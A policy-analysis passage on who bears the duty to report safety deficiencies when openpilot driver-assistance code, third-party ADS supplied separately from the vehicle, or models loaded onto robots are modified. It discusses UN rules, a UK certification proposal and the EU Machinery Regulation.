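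Open-source code makes it less clear who must report a deficiency. Anyone can copy openpilot, change how it brakes and publish the result, and owners can install that version on comma.ai's unit. If the changed version fails to stop for a stationary lorry, comma.ai may have made only the hardware. The person who altered the code may be a volunteer who sells nothing, and it is doubtful whether the law would treat them as a manufacturer. Changes can also pass in both directions between the original code and the altered version, so someone may have to trace where the deficiency began.

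A single driver can't notice that the same problem is happening in hundreds of cars. UN rules on driver assistance, in the version on EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver and treat the driver's involvement as making up for what the system cannot do. Those rules settle who should have braked, but they don't give anyone a duty to notice a problem across many cars. The carmaker is hardly better placed to notice it, because it may receive a complaint about steering without knowing that the owner had connected anything to the car.

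Units running openpilot upload driving data to comma.ai by default, so the company is often the only party that could detect a pattern. It would be reasonable to make anyone who publishes a release for others to drive with responsible for reporting its deficiencies, and to expect comma.ai to pass on what it sees in its data about modified versions. The carmaker would still have to report weaknesses in its own cars, such as accepting dangerous steering commands from any device an owner plugs in.

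Regulators who approve vehicles in advance face a similar problem. An October 2026 paper by the British government and its vehicle certification agency (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) considers approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. One supplier's system could then be used in many makes of car without a full assessment each time. The paper warns that suppliers might withhold information from carmakers and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests that suppliers and carmakers share requirements for safety management.

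For robots, the Machinery Regulation will treat anyone who makes a "substantial modification" as the manufacturer, and the modification can be digital. A company that loads a new vision-language-action model onto a hospital's delivery robots could therefore take over the duty to report. But the definition depends partly on whether the change requires new guards or similar protective measures, a test that suits a faster motor better than a model that is worse at recognising people on crutches. Whichever company has the duty can meet it only if reports identify the added software and its version. An accident report that gives only the machine's make and model could send investigators to the wrong company.
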